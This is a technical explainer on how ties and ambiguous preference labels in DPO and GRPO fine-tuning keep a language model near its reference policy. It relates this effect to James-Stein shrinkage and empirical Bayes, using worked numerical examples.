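# Ambiguous feedback as implicit conservatism in preference fine-tuning

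## Preference fine-tuning and the kinds of ambiguous feedback

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in the training of a language model. Judges, who may be people or models standing in for them, compare responses to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of response they preferred. Many pairs of responses have no clear winner because the judge sees no difference, two judges disagree, or nobody compared them. A model trained on much feedback like this often stays close to the model it started from, even though nobody intended to make it cautious. Statisticians deliberately do something similar when they pull noisy estimates toward a default value, and they pull harder when the data are weak. Whether this effect is desirable in a language model depends on what the starting model was like.

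### From pretraining to a preference loss

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over an enormous body of text. The pretrained model can continue any document but doesn't reliably answer a question. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it to imitate good responses to example prompts. They then usually freeze a copy of the fine-tuned model, called the reference policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions, which here is a model that assigns a probability to every possible response. For preference fine-tuning, the reference policy is also the base model, meaning the model before that stage begins.

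Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. Response A is "Ten minutes." Response B is "Ten minutes, then cool it in cold water so that it peels easily." A judge picks B. The training record holds the prompt $x$, the winner $y_w$ (B) and the loser $y_l$ (A).

To turn such records into something a computer can optimize, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a number, the reward $r$, and makes the chance of winning depend on the gap between the two numbers:

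$$P(B \succ A) = \sigma(r_B - r_A), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each wins half the time. If B's reward is higher by 1, B has a 73% chance of winning, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Adding five points to both rewards leaves these probabilities unchanged, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises against treating a reward as an absolute measure of quality.

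A reward model is a network that outputs such a number for any prompt and response. Developers fit it by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all the recorded pairs, which amounts to logistic regression on reward differences. They then train the policy $\pi$ to earn high reward without wandering too far from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

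The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average of $\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ over responses sampled from the new policy, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. The coefficient beta ($\beta$) sets how strongly the new policy is penalized for moving away from the reference policy. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this penalty as the most popular form of regularization in the field as of 2026. Lambert explains that regularization is used because a reward model is only a proxy, and a policy that optimizes it too hard can produce repeated text, switch languages or write fluent mathematics with absurd answers.

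Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. The policy that maximizes the objective above has a known form, and from that form one can read a reward off the policy itself, as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that cancels within a pair. The reward margin of a pair is then

$$m = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

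and the DPO loss is $-\log \sigma(m)$, averaged over pairs.

When training starts, the policy equals the reference policy, so the margin on the egg pair (and on every other pair) is exactly zero. Suppose training doubles the probability of B and halves that of A. The difference of log ratios is then $\log 4$, about 1.39. With beta at 0.1, the margin is 0.14, and the implied chance that B wins rises from 50% to 53%. To reach 73%, the odds of B against A would have to grow by a factor of about 22,000. This is less extreme than it sounds, because the probability of a response is a product over its tokens, and on a 200-token response a change of 5% per token nearly produces that factor.

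### Five things that go by the name of ambiguous feedback

The simplest case is an explicit tie, where the judge reads both egg answers and presses a button marked "tie". This is direct evidence that the reward gap is small, at least for this judge, but not that it is zero. Rao and Kupper, two statisticians who extended the Bradley-Terry model in 1967, reasoned that a judge declares a tie whenever the difference falls below the judge's threshold of perception. The plain Bradley-Terry formula has no outcome for a tie, so developers drop the pair, enter it as half a win for each side, or use a loss with a third outcome. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposes the third approach.

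On Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, voters can choose "both are bad" as well as a tie. The two votes should be counted separately because a tie is a relative judgment and "both are bad" is an absolute one. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, model "both are bad" as a judgment that neither answer meets the voter's standard, so one answer could still be much better than the other. On pairs of models that had not changed, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024, while the share of ties stayed flat.

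Now take away the tie button and let a hundred judges choose between the egg answers. Fifty like the tip about cold water, and fifty wanted a number and nothing else. If a share $p$ of the labels favors B, the average loss on the pair is

$$-p \log \sigma(m) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-m)$$

which is lowest at $m = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. For an even split that is zero. So the loss treats the pair as a tie although not one of the hundred judges was indifferent, and strong feelings in opposite directions leave the same trace as a hundred shrugs. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, build ties in just this way, by letting each response win equally often. They show that such a pair has no effect on a policy that already gives both responses equal implicit reward, and that it pushes the margin back toward zero on a policy that does not.

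A forced choice on a near-tie is worse. A single judge who sees no real difference must still pick a winner, and clicks B because it was on the right. The resulting record is identical to one in which A would have harmed the user. Since the loss $-\log \sigma(m)$ keeps falling as the margin $m$ grows, training pushes toward B, and nothing in this record limits the push. The randomness averages out only if the data contain many similar near-ties with clicks going both ways. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists as a key limitation of DPO that most existing methods treat a marginal preference the same as a strong one.

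A pair of responses that nobody compared contributes no term to the loss. Its margin can still move, because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a preference for practical tips learned from questions about rice will carry over to questions about eggs. A missing comparison therefore constrains the model less than a tie, whose balanced labels hold the margin near zero when training on other pairs would shift it.

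The last case arises in reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which sample several responses to one prompt and score each against the rest. If every sampled egg answer says ten minutes, an automatic grader that checks only the number of minutes gives each one a reward of 1, and by the usual convention each receives an advantage of zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward-driven part of the gradient then vanishes, leaving only the KL penalty if the developers use one. The same happens if every answer is wrong and gets a reward of 0. Equal rewards are therefore poor evidence of equal quality, since they often arise because the grader is coarse or the prompt is too easy or too hard.

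### Implicit conservatism

Implicit conservatism is closeness to the reference policy that results from the feedback data, beyond what a stronger penalty or a shorter training run would produce. The distinction is easy to miss in practice because all three lead to a low KL divergence at the end of training.

When a fine-tuned policy stays close to its reference policy, the first explanation to rule out is a large beta. If a share $p$ of judges truly prefers B to A, the ideal DPO policy shifts the log odds of B against A by $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ relative to the reference. For a preference of 73%, the shift is about 10 when beta is 0.1 and about 2 when beta is 0.5. A larger beta therefore reduces movement on every pair where judges have a preference, including pairs where one answer is plainly better. Ambiguity reduces the target shift only on the ambiguous pairs, and at $p = 0.5$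 that shift is zero for every beta. Some restraint may spill over to the clear pairs through shared parameters, but their targets don't change.

Early stopping and a small learning rate also differ from ambiguity in that they limit how far training moves the policy toward its optimum. If a clear pair's margin was still growing when the run ended, it will grow further if the run continues, and a policy trained with a small learning rate makes the same progress over more steps. An evenly split pair with a margin of zero is already at its optimum, so more training on it does not increase the margin.

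One way to test this is to add ambiguous pairs and measure KL divergence to the reference policy, while holding beta, the learning rate and the number of passes over the clear pairs fixed. If the length of the run is fixed instead, tied pairs take up steps that would have gone to clear ones, and the result partly reflects early stopping. Chen, Yang and colleagues ran a similar comparison, training DPO with and without tied pairs, and found that the tied pairs kept the policy closer to the reference.

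Implicit conservatism also differs somewhat from what Lambert calls implicit regularization, which is the tendency of reinforcement learning to forget less than supervised fine-tuning does. He attributes that tendency to training on the policy's own samples, so it comes from the algorithm, and swapping the labels would not remove it.

### How common ambiguous pairs are, and where they go

Ties are common wherever judges may report them. *DIAL* (2026), a study of language models as judges, gives label counts for three datasets. In its Chatbot Arena sample of 7,738 records, 814 are ties (11%) and another 1,494 are "both bad" (19%). In MT-Bench, a smaller benchmark with human comparisons, 357 of 1,199 records are ties (30%). Ties are more common when the models are closely matched. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of Arena models with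 plenty of votes, and 21.1% among pairs in which neither model wins much more often than the other. Preference fine-tuning often compares two samples from a single model, so the second figure is probably the better guide to its tie rate.

Training datasets often obscure this because many offer no tie option. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected 40,476 comparisons on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better" for each response, with no neutral option. The team kept the three most mutually consistent judgments per pair, discarded pairs where those three were more than two points apart, and rounded the average. Some pairs still came out as "A = B", which under this procedure can happen only when two judges found one response slightly better and the third found the other slightly better. This two-to-one split is weak evidence of a preference, but the dataset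 records it as equality, and the team excluded these pairs from reward model training.

The same dataset offers a warning about reading tie rates as facts about responses. Judgments for the general, science and code prompts cluster at a clear "better" for one side or the other, while those for the multilingual prompts cluster around zero. A different vendor supplied the multilingual annotators, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the other vendor had trained its people, explicitly or not, to give firmer verdicts. (Easier prompts are their other guess.)

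Developers have mostly excluded weak preferences from training. Meta's annotators for Llama 3 graded each preference as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the team used only the top two grades for the reward model and DPO, and discarded pairs with similar responses. *HelpSteer2* (2024) likewise dropped every pair with identical helpfulness scores before DPO. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes an online stage that had a similar result without a discard rule. A reward model picked the best and the worst of several samples, so the near-ties in between never became pairs.

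Some evidence supports discarding ambiguous pairs. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) ran DPO on only the tenth of the UltraFeedback dataset with the clearest margins. The resulting model beat one trained on the full set by 3 to 8 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of chat quality. The benchmark result doesn't establish how the discarded pairs would have affected the rest of the model's behavior.

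More recent pipelines often go further and deliberately construct pairs with a clear contrast. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model family, describes its preference data as high-contrast pairs. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), in about half of them (125,000 pairs) the winner comes from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the loser from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, so model size determines the label. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) uses a preference dataset from the Olmo 3 project that pairs the same two models. Plain filtering is also still used, as in the DPO pipeline in *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026), which removes pairs with equal scores.

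Discarding a tie removes the evidence that two responses are equally good, as if they had never been compared. It also removes any constraint the pair placed on the margin between them. In pipelines that discard ties, explicit ties therefore can't be what keeps the model near its reference policy.

Mistral took a different approach in *Ministral 3* (2026). The current policy produces two responses, a reward model estimates the probability that each is the better one, and the DPO loss weights both preference directions by those probabilities instead of using a hard label. If the reward model gives B a 52% chance of being better than A in the egg pair, the loss is lowest when the margin in favor of B is about 0.08. Training on a hard label for B would keep increasing the margin past that point.

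## Shrinkage and empirical Bayes

A single click in favor of response B is weak evidence about how much better B is. A statistician estimating the reward margin from it would start with a guess made before the click and move only part of the way toward the margin the click suggests. Statisticians call this shrinkage and the initial guess the center.

### The posterior mean as a weighted average

Let $\theta$ be the true margin of a pair and $z$ a noisy measurement of it. The statistician's belief before the measurement, the prior, is a normal distribution with the center $c$ as its mean and variance $\tau^2$. The measurement is normally distributed around $\theta$ with variance $V$. Bayes' rule multiplies the two densities, so their logarithms add up, apart from constants, to

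$$-\frac{(\theta-c)^2}{2\tau^2}-\frac{(z-\theta)^2}{2V}$$

This is quadratic in $\theta$, so the updated belief, the posterior, is a normal distribution too. Its mean is the value of $\theta$ at which the derivative is zero:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{c/\tau^2+z/V}{1/\tau^2+1/V}=c+w(z-c),\qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V}$$

The estimate is a weighted average of the center and the data, with weights inversely proportional to their variances. If the measurement is as uncertain as the prior, the estimate is halfway between the center and the data. The posterior variance is $wV$, which is smaller than both $\tau^2$ and $V$. Efron's textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* builds the theory of shrinkage from this formula.

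For reward margins, the natural center is zero, the reference policy's own margin. Suppose the prior variance is 1 and the observed margin is 2. If the noise variance is 4, $w$ is 1/5 and the estimate is 0.4. If the noise variance is 0.25, $w$ is 4/5 and the estimate is 1.6.

These noise levels can be expressed as numbers of votes. Near a margin of zero, the log-likelihood of one vote for B, $\log\sigma(m)$, is approximately $-\log 2+m/2-m^2/8$. Up to a constant, this is the log density of a measurement of 2 with variance 4, so one forced choice is about as informative as the noisier of the two measurements above. The most probable margin after one vote is 0.40 with or without the approximation. Measuring a margin of 2 with a noise variance of 0.25 takes about 38 votes, 33 or 34 of them for B.

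### Evidence of indifference and missing information

Suppose sixteen judges compare the two answers about boiling an egg and split eight to eight. By the same approximation, this is a measurement of 0 with a noise variance of 0.25, so the posterior has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.2. For a pair that nobody compared, the posterior is the prior, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The two pairs have the same estimate and differ only in variance, which is lower for the first pair because sixteen people judged it.

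The difference affects how much each estimate moves with new evidence. If four more judges look at each pair and all choose B, their votes amount to a measurement of about 2 with variance 1. On the evenly split pair, the new data get a weight of 0.2/(0.2 + 1), or one sixth, and the estimate rises to 0.33. On the pair without earlier data, the weight is one half and the estimate rises to 1.0.

Evidence of indifference keeps the margin near zero, while missing information leaves it free to change. A low KL divergence at the end of training can occur in either case, so a developer can't infer from it how the model would respond to the next batch of preferences.

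### The James-Stein estimator

All of this depends on having a sensible prior. In 1961 James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave a formula for shrinkage that improves on the raw measurements even when no prior is correct. Take $N$ unknown quantities and measure each one once, with independent normal noise of variance 1. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement $z_i$. The James-Stein estimate is

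$$\hat\theta_i=\left(1-\frac{N-2}{S}\right)z_i,\qquad S=\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i^2$$

If $N$ is at least 3, the expected total squared error of these estimates is lower than that of the raw measurements, whatever the true values are. With one or two quantities, no estimator does at least as well as the raw measurements for all true values and better for some. The center can be any point the statistician fixes in advance, not only zero. If the center is the average of the measurements, $N-3$ replaces $N-2$ and the guarantee holds only with at least four quantities.

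The reason is that noise spreads measurements out. On average, the measurements' sum of squares exceeds that of the true values by $N$, so the measurements as a group lie too far from the center, and pulling them all inward corrects for this. The expected total error of the raw measurements is $N$, and that of the James-Stein estimates is $N-\mathbb{E}[(N-2)^2/S]$. When all the true values lie at the center, the expected total error of the James-Stein estimates is 2, however many quantities there are.

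The guarantee applies only to the total error, so the error on any single quantity can still increase. Efron's chapter reports a simulation with ten true values, nine of them between −0.81 and 1.89 and the tenth at 4. Over a thousand runs, shrinkage lowered the average total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13. It lowered the error on each of the first nine values but nearly doubled it on the tenth, from 1.08 to 2.04.

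*Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) gives the best-known real example, predicting how 18 baseball players would bat over the rest of the 1970 season from their first 45 times at bat. On a transformed scale that makes the noise roughly equal across players, shrinkage toward the average player cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01. Roberto Clemente had started at .400, and the method predicted .290, but he hit .346. Anyone who had followed his career would have known not to pool him with 17 ordinary hitters.

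A preference dataset can also contain outliers like Clemente. If most pairs differ a little in tone and one pair contains an answer that would injure the user, shrinkage toward the typical margin will understate how bad that answer is. To address this problem, Efron and Morris limit how far the method may move any single estimate from its measurement. In the baseball setting, one such limit kept 80% of the expected reduction in error and lowered the worst possible expected error on a single player from 4.60 to 1.52.

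### Estimating the prior from the data

The James-Stein formula is the posterior mean with an estimate in place of the unknown prior variance. If the true values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$, and the noise variance is 1, then the measurements come from a normal distribution with variance $1+\tau^2$, so their spread can be used to estimate $\tau^2$. The posterior mean shrinks each measurement by the fraction $1/(1+\tau^2)$. Efron and Morris point out that $(N-2)/S$ is an unbiased estimate of this fraction, and James and Stein's rule shrinks by that estimate instead. Bayesian estimation with a prior estimated from many related cases is called empirical Bayes.

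When the measurements lie very close together, $(N-2)/S$ exceeds 1 and the formula would push estimates past the center. Capping the fraction at 1 prevents this and lowers the expected error further. Morris (1983), in *Parametric Empirical Bayes Inference*, gives a form of the idea that is easier to remember, in which the estimated prior variance is the observed spread minus the noise variance, or zero if the difference is negative.

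If we measure the margins of a hundred pairs, each with a noise variance of 4, the amount we shrink them toward zero depends on the average squared measurement. If that average is 5, the estimated prior variance is 1, and an observed margin of 2 shrinks to 0.4. If it is 20, the estimated prior variance is 16, and the same margin shrinks only to 1.6. If it is 3.5, noise alone can account for the spread, and every margin shrinks to zero. (Morris adds a small correction that hardly matters with a hundred pairs.) The estimate for one pair therefore depends on the other 99 measurements, which is reasonable only if those pairs are relevant to it.

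Real preference data also have unequal noise, since some pairs get one judge and others get ten. Morris warns against using Stein's formula in that case, because it shrinks everything by the same fraction. Each measurement needs its own weight, $\tau^2/(\tau^2+V_i)$, with a shared estimate of $\tau^2$. Efron and Morris did this for rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest measured rate was 0.293 above what its age distribution predicted, but its standard error was 0.304, and its estimate fell to 0.035. The second-highest city had a measured excess of 0.214 and a standard error of only 0.039. Its estimate fell only to 0.192, which put it above the first city. Similarly, a response that won 30 of 38 comparisons ought to rank above one that won its only comparison.

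### Shrinkage in current training methods

The closest analogue in preference learning to the toxoplasmosis calculation models differences in how raters use rating scales. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) uses PRISM, a public dataset in which people from 75 countries scored model responses from 0 to 100. A reward model trained on everyone's preferences assigns each response a reward, and for each of 1,394 raters, Raj fits a straight line that predicts the rater's score from this reward. A line fitted to only six ratings is very noisy, so PEBS pulls each rater's slope and offset toward the average over all raters. It calculates the weights as for the cities and estimates the prior variance by Morris's subtraction rule.

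A common line for all raters predicted held-out scores with a root-mean-square error of 25.52 points. Fitting a separate line for each rater reduced the error to 23.73, and adding shrinkage reduced it to 23.33. Most of the total reduction of 8.58% came from treating raters separately. Shrinkage helps more when ratings are scarce. Shrunken lines beat the common line once a rater has given five ratings, while unshrunk lines need about twenty to match it. At around three ratings, even the shrunken lines are worse than the common line.

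The benefit for preference pairs is smaller than these numbers suggest. Shrinking only the offsets already gives a 7.46% reduction, but a rater's offset cancels when that rater compares two responses. Only the slope can change the margin between them, and a positive slope can't change which response comes out ahead, so accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.34%. The Bradley-Terry loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7% on average, though it barely changed for the median pair.

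PEBS also makes estimates worse for some raters, as the theory predicts. Errors fell for 71.9% of raters and rose for the other 28.1%. Estimates for raters with few ratings move furthest toward the average, and Raj recommends checking minority raters separately where unusual views matter. In a test on coherence scores from another dataset, PEBS cut the error by 42% with a reward model built on Phi-3-medium but more than doubled it with models built on Llama-3-8B and Yi-1.5-34B.

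In reinforcement learning, the noisy quantity is a prompt's average reward, which GRPO estimates from a group of responses and uses as its baseline. With four responses, the estimate is poor. If the policy solves a problem half the time, one group in eight will contain only successes or only failures. *EBPO* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shrinks each group's average toward the policy's average reward over all prompts so far, and shrinks it more when groups are small or prompts are similar in difficulty. It skips Morris's subtraction, because the difference can turn negative during training, and uses the raw variance of the group averages as the prior variance. That overstates the prior variance, so the method shrinks the averages less than it should in theory.

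They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems grouped by topic and averaged its accuracy over five benchmarks:

| Responses per prompt | GRPO | EBPO |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.72% | 64.39% |
| 8 | 54.26% | 65.54% |
| 16 | 63.16% | 64.64% |
| 32 | 62.91% | 62.41% |

The advantage is large for small groups and disappears at 32 responses per prompt, as expected, because an average of 32 rewards is already fairly accurate. But GRPO did worse with eight responses than with four, which the theory doesn't predict, so some of the 11-point gap at eight is probably due to variation between runs. The gains on two other models at four responses per prompt were only about 1 and 1.5 points.

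Grouping problems by topic addresses the Clemente problem. A single average across simple arithmetic and olympiad problems is a bad center for shrinking the estimates of either. When training covers one topic at a time, the running average can adapt to the current topic.

Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, use a different center, the average reward of the other prompts in the same batch. They leave each response out of its own baseline, which makes the baseline independent of that response. Shrinkage therefore biases the baseline but not the policy gradient, the direction in which training moves the policy. They report relative gains of 2.3% to 5.5% over the same method without shrinkage on mathematics benchmarks, with four responses per prompt. Gradient variance fell by 11.2% to 67.1%, depending on the experiment. The estimated amount of shrinkage declined when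 they sampled more responses, and as training went on and the policy's answers became more uniform.

Zeng and colleagues also ran the test closest to preference fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on prompts from six preference and instruction datasets, with rewards from a model fitted to 700,000 preference pairs. The win rate rose from 55.3% to 56.7% on the first version of Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, and from 5.6% to 7.4% on the second. On creative writing, it rose from 20.2% to 23.4%.

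Two other methods take their centers from more distant sources. *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) shrinks a prompt's success rate toward its own rate in earlier passes over the data, giving older results less weight because the policy has changed since. On six mathematics benchmarks, this method beat GRPO by 3.43 points with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 2.32 points with an 8-billion-parameter one.

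*V0.5* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2026) shrinks the baseline toward the prediction of a separate, frozen model that estimates how well the policy will do on a prompt. It also tests that prediction against the observed rewards, which are 1 for success and −1 for failure. Suppose the predicted average is −0.6 and all four responses fail. Chance could explain a gap that small, so the baseline stays at −0.6. If the prediction is instead 0.5, the formula gives the same four failures a weight of 0.89, and the baseline drops to −0.83.

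### Where the analogy with fine-tuning is loose

These methods all shrink toward averages or predictions of ratings and rewards, not toward the base model. In the reinforcement learning methods, shrinkage changes the standard for scoring a response, which can make the policy move more. For example, when every answer in a group fails, EBPO usually pushes the policy away from those answers, whereas plain GRPO would get no signal from the group. The benchmark gains are good evidence that shrinkage improves noisy estimates of reward, but not that a policy should stay near its starting point.

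Preference fine-tuning can itself be described as shrinkage, with the reference policy as the center and beta as the strength of the prior. Beta fits this role badly because developers usually tune it rather than estimate it. In a single training run, Han and colleagues compute the shrinkage of the baseline from the observed rewards but set the KL coefficient to 0.001 by hand. Kim and colleagues drop the KL term on the grounds that it may restrict exploration. Choosing the beta with the best benchmark score does use data, but it optimizes the score rather than estimating the spread of true margins.

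Ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared size of a model's coefficients, is a closer statistical analogue of a fixed beta. The penalty is equivalent to a normal prior centered at zero. In their textbook chapter *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression*, Efron and Hastie note that ridge regression lacks a guarantee like James and Stein's and has no foolproof method for choosing the strength of its penalty.

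This matters most when the center is wrong. Suppose that ten true values each lie 5 units from the center and the noise variance is 1. The raw measurements have an expected total squared error of 10. Assuming a prior variance of 1 halves each measurement's distance from the center and raises the expected error to 65. The James-Stein rule shrinks the measurements by only about 3%, because $S$ is around 260 when they lie this far from the center, and by Efron and Morris's bound its expected error is at most 9.75. The rule is safe because it shrinks less when the data conflict with the center, as the method of Zhang and colleagues also does. With a fixed beta, the penalty for moving away from the reference policy is just as strong on the kinds of requests where that policy is badly wrong.

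No one fit the reference policy as a prior over preferences, either. In the baseball example, the center is the average of the quantity the statistician wants to know. The reference policy is trained to imitate example responses, so its probabilities reflect how typical a response is of those examples, including its length and phrasing. A typical response may well be good, especially if the examples were good, but that is an assumption about the examples. The KL penalty can be interpreted exactly as treating the reference policy as a prior, but this doesn't show that the reference policy is a good choice of prior.

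DPO also differs from shrinkage in how it handles weak data. In the worked example, a prior variance of 1 held the margin to 0.4 after a single vote for B, but the DPO loss sets no such limit on a single label. DPO can therefore move the policy further from the reference on a pair with one careless click than on a pair with fifty careful but divided votes.

A trained policy does not store posterior variance either. The evenly split pair and the pair without data may both have a margin of zero in the network. If developers drop the split votes and continue training on new preferences alone, the loss no longer distinguishes between the two pairs.

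## The KL penalty as an update from the base model

A short calculation shows in what sense the KL penalty treats the reference policy as a prior. The best policy maximizes reward minus the KL penalty, which for a single prompt is a sum over all possible responses:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

### The best policy under the penalty

The probabilities have to sum to 1. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalizing a model's answers as it generates them, handles this constraint with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ and sets the derivative for each response to zero:

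$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

Since $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are the same for every response, the log ratio must equal $r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant. Exponentiating, and choosing the constant so that the probabilities sum to 1, gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective is strictly concave, so it has no other maximum.

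Suppose the egg question has only two possible answers, A (ten minutes and nothing else) and B (with the tip about cold water). The reference policy gives A a probability of 20% and B 80%, and A's reward is higher by 1. With beta at 1, the odds of A over B grow by a factor of 2.72, which raises A's probability from 20% to 40%. With beta at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and A's probability rises above 99.9%.

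If every response earns the same reward $c$, the factor $e^{c/\beta}$ cancels from the numerator and every term of $Z$. The optimum is then exactly the reference policy for any value of $\beta$. A policy that had already drifted from the reference would have to return to it, rather than just stop learning, because the penalty would be the only term left that depended on the policy.

The optimum also gives zero probability to any response that has zero probability under the reference policy, as *From Approximation to Emergence* points out. Real language models give every string at least a tiny probability, so the practical limit is on how much a probability can grow. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) relies on the ratio of the optimal policy to the reference policy being bounded. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the ratio can't exceed $e^{R/\beta}$. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$,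 this bound is the same 22,000, which is loose.

### The Bayesian reading

The optimal policy has the form of Bayes' rule, a prior multiplied by a likelihood and then normalized. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) takes the reference policy as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the likelihood. In its example, the reward of a text is the log of the probability that the text is inoffensive. When $\beta = 1$, $e^{r}$ is that probability, and the optimal policy is the reference policy's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Sampling from the reference policy and discarding each text with the probability that it is offensive would produce the same distribution.

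With beta at 0.1, the formula raises the probability to the tenth power, as if ten independent checks had all found the text inoffensive. Using a small beta therefore means counting the same evidence many times. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) accordingly calls $e^{r/\beta}$ a pseudo-likelihood and the result a generalized Bayes update.

The posterior $\pi^*$ is a distribution over responses and takes the reward as given, whereas the posterior in shrinkage is a distribution over the true margin. If $\pi^*$ spreads its probability over many answers, that reflects the reference policy and the rewards, not doubt about whether the rewards are right.

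Korbak and colleagues think the Bayesian view explains what the penalty is for. The penalty makes the target a whole distribution. Without it, the best policy would put all its probability on the text with the highest reward, even if the reward were perfectly accurate. The Bayesian view also separates cases where developers define the wrong target from cases where training misses the right one.

Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, show that the target $\pi^*$ does not depend on any particular training method. Without changing the model's parameters, they run several copies of it on a task, dropping copies that score poorly under a separately trained value function and duplicating those that score well. As the number of copies grows, the results approach samples from $\pi^*$, provided the value function is accurate. On simulated shopping, science and crafting tasks,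 the method beat prompting and, with enough computation, GRPO.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, go further and treat reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as one way of conditioning a pretrained model, much as a prompt does. They are unsure whether this is the best description of models trained on human feedback. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their own view doesn't explain why reward in such training grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, and that it is little help in choosing settings such as beta.

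### The odds formula

$Z$ is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a language model. It cancels when one response's probability is divided by another's:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(B)}{\pi^*(A)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}+\frac{r_B-r_A}{\beta}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap equals $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that a judge prefers B. Substituting this gives the formula that Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, prove for perfect data and perfect optimization:

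$$\frac{\pi^*(B)}{\pi^*(A)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In the egg example, the reference odds are 4 to 1 in favor of B. If judges split evenly, the factor is 1 for any beta, so the odds stay at 4 to 1. If 60% prefer B, the factor is 1.5 with beta at 1, and the odds become 6 to 1. With beta at 0.1, the factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, and the odds become 231 to 1. The table gives the new odds in favor of B for these and some closer splits.

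| Judges who prefer B | beta = 1 | beta = 0.5 | beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 51% | 4.2 to 1 | 4.3 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
| 55% | 4.9 to 1 | 6 to 1 | 30 to 1 |
| 60% | 6 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 231 to 1 |

Near-ties are conservative only when beta is large enough. With beta at 0.1, a 51% preference moves the odds as far as a 60% preference does with beta at 1. Keeping the odds within 10% of the base model's requires a beta more than ten times the reward margin. That means a beta of about 0.42 for a 51% preference and about 4.3 for a 60% preference. Developers commonly run DPO with beta at 0.1 or lower, so even a preference very close to a tie can shift the odds noticeably, although an exact tie leaves them unchanged.

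GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) work out a more extreme case in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.1, then with beta at 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used, the higher-reward response ends up about $10^{43}$ times as likely. (Beta matters only relative to the scale of the rewards, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving beta.) When the rewards are exactly equal, the two responses keep their reference odds however small beta is. For example, if two correct solutions to a mathematics problem each get a reward of 1, weakening the penalty does not make the one that the reference policy rarely produces more likely relative to the other.

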